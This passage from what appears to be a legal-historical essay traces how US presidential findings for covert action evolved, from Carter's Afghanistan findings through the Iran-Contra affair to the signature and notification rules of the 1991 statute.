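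Findings under Carter were often broader. On 26 June 1979 a committee of his senior advisers discussed helping rebels against Afghanistan's communist government. According to the National Security Council's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, they asked the CIA to draft a finding "with as much flexibility built into the plan as possible". Carter signed two findings on 3 July. The first covered Afghanistan and authorised propaganda, radio broadcasts and support for the insurgents "either in the form of cash or non-military supplies", which the CIA could provide alone or through other countries. The second applied worldwide and authorised the agency to expose the Afghan government as "despotic and subservient to the Soviet Union" and to publicise the insurgents' cause.

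Carter signed another finding the same day, authorising the CIA to give "funds and guidance" to "democratic Grenadian political elements" who opposed their Marxist government. He did not name the recipients or set a limit on the money.

These documents left many decisions to the CIA. In August the CIA's *Report Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1979) described its propaganda work on Afghanistan and mentioned that 23 "agents of influence" had used its briefings. The worldwide finding gives no indication of who such people might be or in which countries they might work. Carter's signature proves that he approved a propaganda campaign, but not that he knew about any of the 23 agents.

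A broad finding could still set limits. The finding on Afghanistan allowed only non-military supplies. The CIA's papers for the June meeting had included an option to send limited military supplies through Pakistan, but the committee did not discuss it. After Soviet forces invaded in December 1979, Carter signed a new finding for lethal aid, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Special Coordination Committee meeting memcon ("Iran and Afghanistan")*. Under the earlier wording, sending arms required a separate decision by the President. If the finding had merely authorised "support" for the rebels, his subordinates might have been able to make that decision.

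The worldwide finding on Afghanistan belonged to a category that officials had created late in Ford's presidency. According to the State Department's account, this category covered lower-risk work toward broad policy goals, using agents and foreign contacts the CIA already had. The CIA then drafted papers called "Perspectives" on the themes its officers should stress, and the State Department cleared them. At first these papers did not have to go to the President, but the CIA normally reported the initiatives in them to Congress, so the committees could learn details that the President had never considered.

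From 1978, Carter approved these activities as separate items added to an existing worldwide finding, which involved him more closely in the details. Riskier or more expensive operations needed either their own finding or a memorandum of notification. The memorandum was originally a way to add such operations to a general programme, and only later gained the wider use it has today.

The State Department's editors describe the worldwide category as a response to Hughes-Ryan. One practical argument for such broad findings was that a President who had to consider every minor news placement would have had less time for the dangerous operations. However, broad findings revived the problem the Church Committee had criticised in general approvals. The law required a judgment on "each such operation", but officials could satisfy it by describing the operation in very general terms.

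### Leaks and lost operations

The administration's main objection to Hughes-Ryan was that too many people would learn the CIA's secrets. Colby warned Ford that the law would send reports to six committees and that House rules entitled every member to see any committee's records. He blamed this rule for the leak of his testimony on Chile. In January 1975, Kissinger told Ford in *Congressional Oversight of CIA* that if the agency could not keep its operations secret, it would find it harder to recruit agents and win the cooperation of foreign officials.

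Neither of them objected in these papers to the President's having to decide. They wanted fewer people to receive the reports, and Ford approved a proposal to support a single joint committee on intelligence. Kissinger also conceded that Congress had kept secrets well under the older arrangement, in which the CIA briefed a few subcommittees. But Colby's testimony on Chile, given under that arrangement, leaked before Congress passed Hughes-Ryan.

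The leaks continued. In Italy, press reports began within weeks of Colby's briefings and alleged that the CIA had paid politicians at least $6 million since 8 December. Colby replied that the agency had not spent a cent. The publicity helped stop an operation that the President had approved and properly reported, which supports Colby's warning. But Scowcroft traced some of the leaks to the Pike Committee's draft report, and Congress would probably have investigated the CIA even without Hughes-Ryan. The case therefore does not show that the required briefings caused all the damage.

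Critics could also cite Angola, where the United States supported two factions in the civil war. Radsan lists this intervention among the causes of Hughes-Ryan, but Ford approved it in July 1975, more than six months after he signed the law. The State Department's *SFRC* (1975), a memorandum named for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, records that the CIA had briefed some of the committee's members within about a week of Ford's approval. On 28 July, a Senate subcommittee questioned officials in secret for an hour and three quarters. Ingersoll (1975), in *SFRC Subcommittee Hearing on Angola*, reported that only the chairman, Dick Clark, stayed throughout and that four other senators attended part of the hearing.

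The *New York Times* exposed the operation on 25 September. According to the Center for National Security Studies' *CIA's Secret War in Angola*, two newspapers reported in November that Colby had briefed senators on it in a closed session. Somebody had leaked the briefing, but this does not show whether the source was in Congress or the administration. Congress later ended American involvement with a law that Clark sponsored. That was a serious drawback of telling Congress for the administration, but it gave those who had voted for Hughes-Ryan a reason to require the reports, because Congress could cut off money only for operations it knew about.

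The Tehran rescue is the best support for the objection, because particular people were in danger. Canada had agreed to help only if Congress was not told. Frank Carlucci, then the CIA's deputy director, later said he believed the six Americans would still have been in Iran if the administration had not accepted that condition. But this is an argument about when to tell Congress, since Carter could have made a finding without telling anyone outside the government.

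Hughes-Ryan did not end covert action. Carter approved aid to Afghan rebels in July 1979, and by the State Department's account it grew into the longest and largest covert operation in American history up to that time. Radsan concludes that the legal checks on covert action have not damaged the country. A more reasonable complaint was that too many people were informed. After both chambers created intelligence committees, reports went to eight committees, which Bruemmer and Silverberg say involved more than 200 members and aides.

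The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 reduced the eight committees to two. It made advance notice the normal rule by requiring agencies to tell the intelligence committees about significant operations they were planning. The President could withhold advance notice in some cases if he later reported "in a timely fashion" and gave his reasons. Congress had thus kept the phrase that caused the original dispute. It also limited the duty to inform to what was consistent with the President's constitutional powers, which gave a future President an argument for not informing the committees.

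The Act grew out of a 263-page charter for the intelligence agencies that senators proposed in 1978. The charter would have replaced Hughes-Ryan with new procedures for approving covert action. After two years of argument with the executive branch, Congress enacted only three paragraphs, which left the President's duty to make a finding as it had stood since 1974.

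## How did the Iran-Contra affair get around the finding?

In November 1985 the CIA helped to fly American-made missiles to Iran without a presidential finding. President Reagan signed one ten days later to approve the flight, and his national security adviser later destroyed it. Reagan signed findings for more arms sales in January 1986 and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. His adviser said Reagan never learned that some of the money from the sales was going to rebels in Nicaragua.

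Iran was at war with Iraq and needed weapons. Militants with ties to Iran were holding Americans hostage in Lebanon, and Reagan hoped Iran could get them released. In public he refused to make deals with terrorists and pressed other countries not to arm Iran. National Security Council staff ran the secret arms sales to Iran. They were also supplying the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, although in October 1984 Congress had barred agencies involved in intelligence from spending money on them.

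Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988), one from each chamber, held joint hearings and first published their report in November 1987. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel appointed by federal judges to prosecute crimes in the affair, examined Reagan's conduct in *President Reagan*, a chapter of his 1993 final report.

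### The flight without a finding

Israel made the first sales in August and September 1985, sending Iran 504 American-made anti-tank missiles, and one hostage came home. In November the Israelis and the council's staff planned to send 80 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles, switching planes in Portugal because a direct flight from Israel to Iran would attract attention.

Portugal refused to let the cargo through. Oliver North, the Marine officer on the council's staff who was managing the operation, asked the CIA for help. Duane Clarridge, a senior CIA officer, tried to get the clearances. When the Israelis lost the use of their aircraft, the CIA provided an airline it secretly owned, and one of the airline's planes took 18 missiles to Tehran on 24 and 25 November. The Iranians complained that the missiles could not hit high-flying aircraft, and no hostage came home.

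The congressional committees found that Clarridge and the CIA's air branch had closely managed the airline's flights for two days. CIA officials had said they only gave North the airline's name. Hughes-Ryan required a finding before the CIA carried out such an operation, and nobody had asked Reagan for one.

John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, heard about the flight at seven in the morning on 25 November. His subordinate said the plane had carried oil supplies. McMahon answered that "we can't do that without a Finding". By his own account, he had already told the man not to get involved. He later testified that he had not cared what was on the plane, because using the CIA's airline without a finding was illegal.

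McMahon's reaction is good evidence that Hughes-Ryan had changed how senior CIA officials thought. In the 1960s Richard Helms had let a plot against Castro go ahead, assuming that somebody had approved it. McMahon told his staff to do nothing more until they had a finding, and the agency's general counsel, Stanley Sporkin, said the remaining missiles should stay in Israel while he looked into the law. But McMahon learned of the flight only after it had landed, so he could not object to it beforehand.

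Senate staff concluded that the flight broke the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*. But Bruemmer and Silverberg, who were CIA lawyers, argued that the agency's employees had acted within existing law.

### The finding of 5 December 1985

McMahon testified that he had asked Sporkin for a finding and "wanted it retroactive to cover that flight". Sporkin remembered only a request to look into the legal position, but he drafted what McMahon described. The document authorised the CIA to help "private parties" free the hostages and allowed the supply of "certain foreign materiel and munitions" to Iran. It declared that "all prior actions" by American officials to further the effort were "hereby ratified". It also instructed the CIA's director not to brief Congress until the President said otherwise.

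Hughes-Ryan had required the President's decision before the November flight, so a signature in December came too late to meet the requirement. The ratification was also dangerously broad. It did not list the actions it approved, so a President who signed it would take responsibility for things nobody had told him about. According to the Independent Counsel, there was no evidence that Reagan had known in advance that the CIA would take part in the flight.

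William Casey, the CIA's director, telephoned the White House to make sure that Reagan had approved the operation and would sign. He then sent over the draft finding on 26 November. John Poindexter presented it to Reagan on 5 December, in one of his first acts as national security adviser, and testified that the President signed it. Poindexter's notes of the briefing mention the finding. Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, was present but could not remember it. Reagan later said he did not recall signing it but did not deny doing so. In his diary that day he described a "complex undertaking with only a few in on it" and said he would not write down what it was.

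Poindexter had skipped the usual review of the finding by other officials. Nobody made a copy, even for the CIA, and McMahon knew of no other case like it. On the day Reagan signed, Poindexter briefed Secretary of State George Shultz about Iran by telephone but did not mention the finding. Two days later, Shultz and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger argued against the arms sales at a meeting with Reagan. Weinberger said the sales would be illegal. Shultz recalled Reagan replying that the American people would never forgive him if he failed to free the hostages "over this legal question".

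The arms sales became public on 3 November 1986, after a report in the Lebanese press. Poindexter destroyed the signed finding on or about 21 November. He believed it would cause Reagan "significant political embarrassment", because it described a plain exchange of arms for hostages when the administration was claiming that it had wanted better relations with Iran. The finding was also evidence that the government had known about the November 1985 missiles, which Poindexter and others were trying to conceal.

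Poindexter had already begun using a later finding, from January 1986, to conceal the earlier shipments. On 12 November, at a meeting Reagan attended, he told congressional leaders that American contacts with Iran had begun in 1985 but that no material had changed hands while officials were assessing the contacts and preparing a finding. This was false, but neither Reagan nor anyone else from the administration corrected him. The Senate staff's report of January 1987 still dated the first finding to January 1986.

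Sporkin's unsigned text of the December finding survived, as did Poindexter's notes, and Poindexter admitted what he had done. If he had thrown away his notes and denied everything, investigators would have struggled to prove that Reagan had signed it.

### The findings of January 1986

On 2 January 1986 an Israeli official, Amiram Nir, brought the White House a plan to sell Iran 4,000 more anti-tank missiles. Poindexter realised at once that it would need a finding. Four days later he showed Reagan a draft, intending only to discuss it. Reagan did not realise this and signed the draft after reading it.

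Reagan's advisers met the next day to debate the plan. Shultz and Weinberger objected again, and Reagan decided to go ahead. His signature on the draft showed that he agreed with the proposal, but he had signed it before hearing the objections that a formal review was supposed to bring out.

American law restricted what Israel could do with American weapons, so Attorney General Edwin Meese advised that the United States sell its own missiles directly. Under the new plan, the Pentagon would transfer the missiles to the CIA, and Richard Secord, a retired general already working with North to supply the Contras, would handle the sale.

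Reagan signed the final finding on 17 January. It differed from the text he had read on 6 January only by adding "third parties" to those the CIA could assist. Its stated purposes were a more moderate government in Iran, better intelligence, and freedom for the hostages. A covering memorandum explained the new arrangements, but Reagan did not read it. Poindexter briefed him aloud and wrote "RR per JMP" on the approval line, putting his own initials after the President's.

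Reagan had therefore read almost all of the finding, but not the paper that explained how his officials would carry it out. That paper referred to Secord only as "an authorized agent." If Reagan had read it, he might have asked who the agent was. The paper also repeated an Israeli claim that Iran was losing ground in the war, which Shultz, Weinberger and McMahon later said contradicted American intelligence. Reagan's diary, in which he wrote "I gave a go ahead," shows that he understood the main decision, which was to sell missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing the hostages.

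The finding also barred the CIA's director from informing Congress until Reagan directed otherwise. The first draft contained the usual instruction to report. Sporkin put it in brackets and wrote the opposite instruction above it, so that the President would have to choose between them.

Meese advised that the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 let Reagan conceal the operation even from the eight congressional leaders who could receive limited notice. The administration later argued that a report would not be "timely" until the hostages were safe. Some hostages remained in captivity, and Congress heard nothing for almost ten months. Walsh thought it was more natural to read the Act as requiring notice to the eight leaders, but he did not consider Meese's view frivolous enough to support a prosecution.

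The secrecy extended to the cabinet. Shultz testified that he did not know Reagan had decided to sell the weapons. Weinberger, whose department supplied them, knew of the decision but testified that he was unaware of the finding. A CIA officer recalled that Weinberger's military assistant, Colin Powell, knew about it.

### What Poindexter left out

The new arrangements gave North control over the profits. An army officer used the wrong stock number and charged the CIA $3,469 for a missile that should have cost $8,435. Iran's intermediary was willing to pay $10,000. In 1986, Secord's companies collected about $16 million more from Iran than they spent on weapons and delivery. About $4 million from the arms sales went to the Contras.

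Poindexter testified that North first suggested this diversion to him in early February 1986, and that he approved it orally after a few minutes' conversation. But North had already told Israeli officials on 6 December 1985, the day after Reagan signed the retroactive finding, that he wanted to use profits from the next arms sale in Nicaragua. The congressional committees also found that Secord had already spent part of a November payment from Israel on the Contras. When Reagan signed the January finding, North, who was running the operation, had a second purpose for it that the finding did not mention.

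Poindexter told the committees that he had kept the diversion from Reagan so that the President could deny knowing about it. He also claimed that he had not needed to ask, because the diversion simply carried out Reagan's policy of supporting the Contras. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because Reagan would not have needed protection from a routine decision.

The Church Committee had warned against both kinds of reasoning in 1975. Reagan had told his aides to keep the Contras together "body and soul" but also to obey the law, which prohibited much of the help the Contras needed. These instructions encouraged his aides to read his wishes broadly.

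A finding requirement could not prevent what Poindexter did, because it had the President judge the operation as his advisers described it and gave him no way of knowing what they had left out. Hughes-Ryan also applied only to the CIA, while North and Secord controlled the payments. Reagan's signature on the January finding proves that he approved the arms sales, but it does not show whether he knew where the profits went.

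There are reasons to doubt Poindexter's account. North testified that he believed Reagan had authorised the diversion. Walsh, the Independent Counsel, found it doubtful that Reagan would have tolerated Iran's repeated bad faith in 1986 unless he knew that the sales were paying for the Contras. But Reagan's desperation to free the hostages could also explain his patience. North had destroyed the records that might have settled the question. Meese's inquiry found a surviving memorandum that mentioned the diversion, but Walsh obtained no direct evidence that Reagan had known of the diversion.

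Presidential deniability had thus survived twelve years of findings. Investigators could not rule out that Poindexter had deliberately kept Reagan ignorant, as he claimed, or that he had lied to protect a President who knew. The Church Committee had likewise been unable to establish what Eisenhower had ordered.

### Could a spoken approval be tested?

After the arms sales became public, Charles Cooper, a senior Justice Department lawyer, argued that the November 1985 flight had been legal because Reagan had approved it orally beforehand. Hughes-Ryan did not require a written finding, so Cooper's "oral finding" was possible, but establishing whether Reagan had made one depended on a few people's memories.

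The main witness was Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, who had told Reagan about the shipment during a summit in Geneva. McFarlane testified that he had informed the President but had not asked for approval, because he thought Reagan's consent to the August sale covered later ones. The witnesses also disagreed about the cargo. Regan remembered McFarlane telling them about HAWK missiles, but Reagan, in written answers to a grand jury, mentioned McFarlane's statement that he had described the shipment as oil-drilling equipment.

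Cooper's argument is weak on this evidence. McFarlane did not ask Reagan to judge whether a CIA operation was important to national security, and there is no sign that Reagan knew the CIA would be involved. He might have approved an Israeli arms sale, but he could hardly have made a finding about CIA help that nobody had mentioned.

Reagan's memory was no more reliable. He first told the Tower Commission, a review board he had appointed, that he had approved the August 1985 sale in advance. At a second interview he said he had not, and he then wrote to the board that he could not remember. He first said that he had objected to the November missile shipment and that it had gone back to Israel, but later said he could not recall any conversation about it.

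Investigators could still test some of these claims. The congressional committees concluded that Reagan had probably approved the August sale, partly because McFarlane had no motive to authorise it on his own and had told others at the time that the President approved. Reagan's diary entry from 23 August records a secret call from McFarlane about the hostages and some decisions that were "easy to make", but Israel had delivered the first missiles three days earlier, so the entry does not prove that Reagan approved them in advance. A year after the November missile shipment, Shultz told an aide that Reagan had admitted knowing about it, and the aide wrote this down.

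Notes like these could be evidence for or against a spoken approval, but only if investigators found them. Walsh obtained some officials' notes of the November 1986 meetings too late to investigate them effectively. Reagan remembered little when Walsh interviewed him in July 1992. A signed finding from before the flight would have shown that Reagan had approved it, provided someone had kept the document.

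The law set no criminal penalty for ignoring the finding requirement, so even clear proof would probably not have led to a prosecution for it. Walsh concluded that Reagan's conduct "fell well short of criminality which could be successfully prosecuted". Juries convicted North and Poindexter of other offences, but appeals judges later overturned those convictions (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

### Was a new law needed?

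The majority on the congressional committees wanted a law requiring the President to put every finding in writing and sign it before the operation began. If there was no time, he could approve the operation aloud but would have to sign within 48 hours. The majority also recommended banning retroactive findings and sending signed copies to the intelligence committees. Congress would have to hear of a covert action within 48 hours of the President approving it.

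Reagan had already accepted similar rules in August 1987, in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He followed it with Directive 286, which also set up the review of draft findings described earlier. Under his new rules, a finding had to be in writing and could not approve an operation retroactively. In an extreme emergency the President could approve an operation orally, but he had to sign a written version within two working days. Congress would normally receive notice within two working days, though Reagan kept an exception for the rarest circumstances, which he could easily have applied to the Iran sales.

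There was also reason to doubt that a presidential order would be enough. An earlier order, Directive 159, required a written decision when the President assigned a covert action to an agency other than the CIA. Walsh found that Reagan had not complied with it in the 1985 arms sales.

Eight Republicans on the committees, including Representative Dick Cheney, disagreed with the majority. They saw the affair as a political failure caused by bad judgment and did not think it proved the need for new law. They also thought Congress should do more to stop its own leaks. Their argument has some support, since Reagan's approval ratings fell steeply within weeks of the arms sales becoming public, before any new law was passed.

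The majority partly agreed, attributing the affair to "the failure of individuals to observe the law" rather than to defects in the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*. *Declassification of Report* (Raul, 1987), a White House memorandum on the committees' draft, notes that the committees used Poindexter's own phrase in saying that the council's staff had decided "to take some risks" with the law to keep helping the Contras. Officials willing to take such risks might also have ignored a stricter rule.

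The Republicans' argument is strongest on the diversion, because no requirement to sign a finding would have made Poindexter tell Reagan about the money. It is weaker on the flight and the retroactive finding. Because the law did not explicitly require findings to be written, a Justice Department lawyer could defend the flight by citing a conversation that nobody had recorded. An explicit ban on retroactive findings would have given Sporkin a reason not to draft one. Voters could not punish Reagan for the arms sales until the Lebanese press revealed them. Congress sided with the majority on written findings and retroactive approval in its 1991 statute.

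## What does the law now require the President to sign?

Since August 1991, a President who wants a covert action has had to record his decision in a written finding and give a signed copy to the chairman of each intelligence committee. The statute (50 U.S.C. § 3093) also bans retroactive findings and covers every part of the government, which closes two of the gaps that officials used in the Iran-Contra affair. But it does not expressly require the President's signature before the action can go ahead.

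### From the 1988 bill to the 1991 Act

The Senate passed a first version in March 1988, by 71 to 19. Most of its rules for findings repeated Reagan's Directive 286. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the bill, *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988), explains that the committee wanted a statute because a later President could change a directive without warning. Officials could also overlook a directive, and Donald Regan, Reagan's chief of staff, had professed ignorance of the one in force during the Iran arms sales.

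The dispute was about when the President had to tell Congress. The bill gave him 48 hours after approving an operation to inform at least four congressional leaders. Charles Cooper, the Justice Department lawyer who had defended Reagan's "oral finding", testified that a President might have to keep an extremely sensitive operation secret for longer, and that the Constitution protected his power to do so. The committee replied that Congress could not use its constitutional powers over money and war if it did not know what the government was doing. The committee said it wanted "only an effective voice in the process", not a veto.

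According to *Intelligence Oversight*, Conner's (1993) history of the legislation, the House never took up the Senate's bill because Reagan would have vetoed it and the House lacked the votes to override him. In October 1989 President George H. W. Bush told the committees that he expected to give notice "within a few days" when he could not give it in advance, but he claimed a constitutional right to wait longer. The Senate committee accepted this and dropped the deadline for notice.

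Both chambers passed a new bill in 1990, after administration officials had indicated that Bush would sign it. On 30 November, with Congress adjourned, he blocked it by not signing it. He objected mainly to one sentence in the definition of covert action. Under that sentence, a US request that a foreign government or a private citizen carry out a covert action on its behalf was itself a covert action and needed a finding. Congress wanted to stop a President from avoiding a finding by having somebody else do the work. Bush thought the sentence was too vague and could have "a chilling effect on the ability of our diplomats" to hold sensitive conversations. The committees' chairmen had assured him the day before that the sentence did not cover preliminary talks.

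By 1991 Congress was in a weaker position because the Gulf War had made Bush very popular and public interest in Iran-Contra had faded. Senator David Boren, the Senate committee's chairman, reached a compromise with Brent Scowcroft, now Bush's national security adviser. The committee's general counsel told Conner that "the political concerns overruled the legal concerns". Bush signed the Act on 14 August 1991.

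The enacted definition leaves out the sentence on requests and refers only to activities "of the United States Government". If an American official asks an ally to sabotage a factory, and the ally uses its own people and money, the President can argue that he needed no finding. Congress gave up a safeguard against one of the methods officials used in the Iran-Contra affair, moving an operation outside the government.

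### What the finding must contain

The Act kept Hughes-Ryan's test that an operation be important to national security and added that it must be "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives". *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the Senate's version of the final bill, explains that the word "identifiable" was meant to prevent vague statements of purpose and policies that officials "contrived after the fact". The President still decides whether an operation meets both tests, but the intelligence committees can now judge it later against an identifiable objective.

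The finding must be in writing. If the country must act immediately and there is no time to write a finding, the President may decide orally, but someone must make a written record at the time, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours of the decision. This limit is separate from the deadline for notifying Congress, which Bush refused to accept.

According to the committee, the rule was meant to stop a subordinate from claiming the President's spoken approval with only his own word as evidence. Robert McFarlane's conversation with Reagan in Geneva would not have met the rule, because nobody recorded a decision about CIA help.

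A finding may not "authorize or sanction" anything that has already happened, except in an emergency under the 48-hour rule. A President can therefore no longer lawfully ratify "all prior actions", as Reagan did in December 1985.

The finding must name every department or agency that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it. The committee considered help significant if one agency does not ordinarily give it to another, but not if it was routine, such as refuelling an aircraft. It also intended the law to cover the President's staff, so that the National Security Council could not run an operation without a finding, as it had under Reagan.

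The rule on outsiders is weaker. A finding must specify whether a third party will fund the operation or take a significant part in it, but need not identify the third party. In July 1987 the Senate committee asked that the report to Congress, rather than the finding, name or describe any private participant. Under the present rule, President Reagan could have approved the use of a "third party" without learning that it was Richard Secord, who was already supplying the Contras.

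A finding may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any American statute. This rule does not mention foreign law, and most covert actions probably break some of it. The bar on breaking American statutes is also limited, because in the committee's view a law restricting the Pentagon's open arms sales would not apply to a covert transfer by the CIA, even if the CIA got the weapons from the Pentagon. The 1986 missile sales used such an arrangement, so the bar might not have prevented them.

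### Where the word "signed" appears

Subsection (a) of section 3093 sets the conditions a finding must meet and does not include a signature among them. The word "signed" appears only once in the section, in paragraph (c)(4), which deals with the copy of the finding for Congress. It appears again in section 3094, which controls spending.

| Provision | What it governs | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3093(a)(1) | The finding itself | "in writing" |
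| Section 3093(c)(4) | The copy for each committee's chairman | "signed by the President" |
| Section 3093(d)(1) | Notice of later changes | "in writing" |
| Section 3094(c) | Spending on the operation | "signed or otherwise issued" |

The present law uses the phrase "signed or otherwise issued", which was also in the 1988 bill. Congress had stronger wording available. The Iran-Contra committees had recommended that findings be "personally signed by the President", and Conner describes the 1990 bill as forbidding any spending until there was "a signed, written finding".

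One could therefore argue that a finding the President has not signed is valid. Suppose the President approves a written finding at a meeting and his national security adviser records the approval on it, as John Poindexter did on the memorandum of January 1986. The finding is in writing and the President has made the decision, so on a literal reading of the law, the CIA could begin spending.

The law's history, however, suggests that the President must sign. Cumming recorded that the law's negotiators listed the President's signature among the new requirements. The words "otherwise issued" probably refer to emergencies, because the Senate committee's report contrasts a signed finding with an oral decision under the 48-hour rule. Paragraph (c)(4) also applies however the President informs Congress, even if he does so late or tells only a few leaders, so he must sign at some point to comply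 with it.

The law is best read as requiring the President to sign every finding as part of his duty to report to Congress. If he failed to sign, he would break that duty, but it would be less clear that the operation itself was illegal. Neither section expressly requires him to sign with his own hand. A lawyer could defend a signature that an aide or a machine added on his instructions, but it would be weaker evidence that he had read the finding.

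The signed copy is useful whichever reading is right. Poindexter could destroy the finding of December 1985 because nobody else had a copy. Today he would also have to retrieve the copies held by two committee chairmen. But this protection begins only when the copies arrive, and paragraph (c)(4) sets no deadline for delivering them. If a President delays telling Congress, the only signed finding may stay inside the executive branch.

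### When Congress hears of it

The President must report a finding to the intelligence committees "as soon as possible" after approving it and before the operation starts. The 1991 Act placed this duty on the President personally, whereas the earlier law had placed it on the heads of agencies. The Act also removed a 1980 clause that had limited the duty to what was consistent with the President's constitutional powers. The Senate committee thought such language might "invite evasion".

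If the President does not notify the intelligence committees in advance, he must inform them "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. By then Congress had used this phrase in three laws without defining it. The committee understood it to mean within a few days, as Bush had promised, but conceded that no statute could take away a power the Constitution gave the President.

In extraordinary circumstances, the President may still limit his report to eight congressional leaders. Critics cited by DeVine complain that members briefed this way cannot take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss the matter with colleagues. Supporters answer that the eight can still take their objections to the President or try to cut off funding. DeVine found nothing in the statute that stops the committees' leaders from sharing what they learn with other members.

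Congress tightened these rules in October 2010. The President must now report findings in writing and give written reasons for any limit on who may see them. He must tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days he must either open it to them or explain again why he cannot. He must also record which members received a finding and when. If a committee asks for the legal basis of an operation, the agencies must supply it. The duty to provide information still allows for protecting especially sensitive secrets.

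In 2014 Congress began requiring a written plan for responding if a type of covert activity becomes public without permission. The text that the Government Publishing Office certified in April 2026 lists two later amendments, in 2019 and 2023, which only adjusted the layout and corrected a word. None of these laws made a signature one of the conditions in subsection (a).

### Changes after the President has signed

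A covert action can grow far beyond what Congress first heard about. Early in 1984 the CIA mined three Nicaraguan harbours under a covert programme for which Reagan had already signed findings. Ten commercial ships struck the mines and two Nicaraguans died. The CIA's director, William Casey, apologised for not properly informing Congress. That June he signed an agreement with the Senate committee to give advance notice of major new steps within existing operations.

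The 1991 Act made it a statutory duty for the President to notify Congress in writing of a "significant change" in a covert action, or of a "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. An undertaking can be significant even if it is within the finding's original scope, as the mining may have been.

The 2010 law lists six things he must consider in deciding whether an undertaking is significant:

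- a significant risk to life
- an expansion of existing authorities
- significant spending
- a need to notify Congress under the spending rules
- a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods
- a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage if the activity became known

He has to weigh these factors, but none of them automatically makes an undertaking significant.

The statute does not use the term "memorandum of notification" and does not clearly require the President to sign one. Congress must receive notice of a change "in the same manner" as a finding, which might mean with a signed copy. But the signature rule, paragraph (c)(4), mentions only findings, while other paragraphs mention both findings and notifications. This suggests that Congress left notifications out of the signature rule.

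The difference could matter a great deal in a long operation. A President might sign a finding for propaganda, and years later a memorandum might report that the same operation now included weapons. The Senate committee assumed that the President would authorise such a change himself. But if the original finding was broad enough to cover weapons, the text requires only that Congress be notified, and his signature might appear only on that finding.

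### Activities that need no finding

The law exempts activities whose primary purpose is to gather intelligence. Hughes-Ryan had exempted only those "intended solely" for that purpose, although the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence believed that neither the CIA nor Congress had ever applied the test so strictly. If the CIA pays a foreign journalist to supply documents and plant an article, it can now argue that it mainly wanted the documents.

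The law also exempts traditional counterintelligence, diplomacy, military activity and law enforcement, along with measures to keep government programmes secure and routine support for other agencies' open work abroad. The committee explained that "traditional" meant customary, and it rejected the claim that secretly selling arms to Iran had been diplomacy.

The military exemption is probably the most important, because the armed forces can do much of what the CIA does. For operations that the government would later acknowledge, the committee tried to distinguish routine support, which is exempt, from support that requires a finding. Hiding weapons abroad or renting a house from an owner who did not know the renters were soldiers would be routine. Soldiers would need a finding if they secretly recruited local people or tried to influence public opinion.

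The line between covert action and traditional military activity is hard to enforce in practice. DeVine describes a military category called "operational preparation of the environment", which covers work in places where American forces may later have to operate. This work can be secret, and the government may hide its role, but the military treats it as traditional military activity and does not report it as covert action. Some in Congress have worried that the Pentagon overuses the label.

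Even under these exemptions, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of certain sensitive military operations, including some cyberattacks outside areas of hostilities. But advance notice is less common than for covert action, and the statute does not require a finding from the President. Two operations with similar effects abroad can therefore leave very different evidence of the President's role.

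### An invented operation

Suppose a ruler is about to cancel an election, and CIA officers propose secretly funding an opposition radio station in a neighbouring country. According to a former CIA official quoted by Conner, committees inside the agency usually ask whether a proposal is practical and legal, and whether the American public would accept it if it became known. Either the director or the National Security Council can reject it.

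This proposal survives, and a draft finding goes to the President. Its stated objective is a free election. It names the CIA, which will pay for the station, and the Defense Department, which will provide a transmitter and engineers. It also states that a third party will take part, without naming the local foundation that will pass on the money. The President signs on Monday. On Tuesday the two committees receive written reports, and their chairmen receive signed copies. One senator objects, but the committees have no veto. On Friday the CIA makes its first payment, probably from a reserve fund that Congress keeps filled for such purposes.

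At nine on a Saturday evening three months later, the President learns that the army is about to attack the station. He approves by telephone a secret effort to disrupt the army's communications, an operation the finding does not cover. An aide writes down the decision as he speaks. The operation can begin at once, but a written finding must exist by nine on Monday evening. The chairmen must then receive a signed copy of it too.

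The following year, the CIA wants to give rifles to the station's supporters. This clearly creates a risk to life, so the President has to notify Congress in writing. If his original finding approved only "support for independent broadcasting", he must also authorise the wider operation. If the finding approved "support for democratic forces", his advisers could say that he had already authorised the rifles, and he might never sign a document that mentions them.

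### The five practices the Church Committee condemned

The Church Committee objected most strongly to the use of plausible denial within the American government, and the 1991 Act largely resolves this objection. The Senate committee still expected covert action to give the United States "a form of plausible denial to the outside world", but not to officials and members of Congress who needed to know. Once the chairmen have a signed finding, a President can hardly deny having approved the operation, though he may still be able to deny knowing about parts the finding does not describe.

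The Act only partly deals with euphemism. A finding must put the President's decision in writing, name the agencies and identify an objective, so a director can no longer rely on unspoken approval. But the law does not require plain language, and "support for democratic forces" can conceal as much as Allen Dulles's talk of Lumumba's "removal" did. The law also does not regulate what advisers tell the President before he signs.

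Subordinates can still use a broad approval to justify particular acts, although they now have to report more of them. The Iran-Contra committees had warned against operations "cloaked by broad Findings", but Congress did not ban such findings. It even dropped the Hughes-Ryan requirement that the President judge "each such operation", and the present definition of covert action can cover several activities. Radsan asks whether a President who had approved killing fifty named members of al-Qaeda could leave the CIA to choose other "similarly situated persons". Congress would probably learn of such a choice through the duty to report significant undertakings, but section 3093 does not clearly require the President to approve each name.

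The Act does not address floating authorisation, in which officials rely on approval from an earlier director or administration. Findings do not expire, and a new President does not have to sign existing ones. The 180-day rule requires him to reconsider who may see a restricted finding, but not whether the operation should continue. He can review old findings, and the committees can urge him to, but an operation may continue for years on a predecessor's signature.

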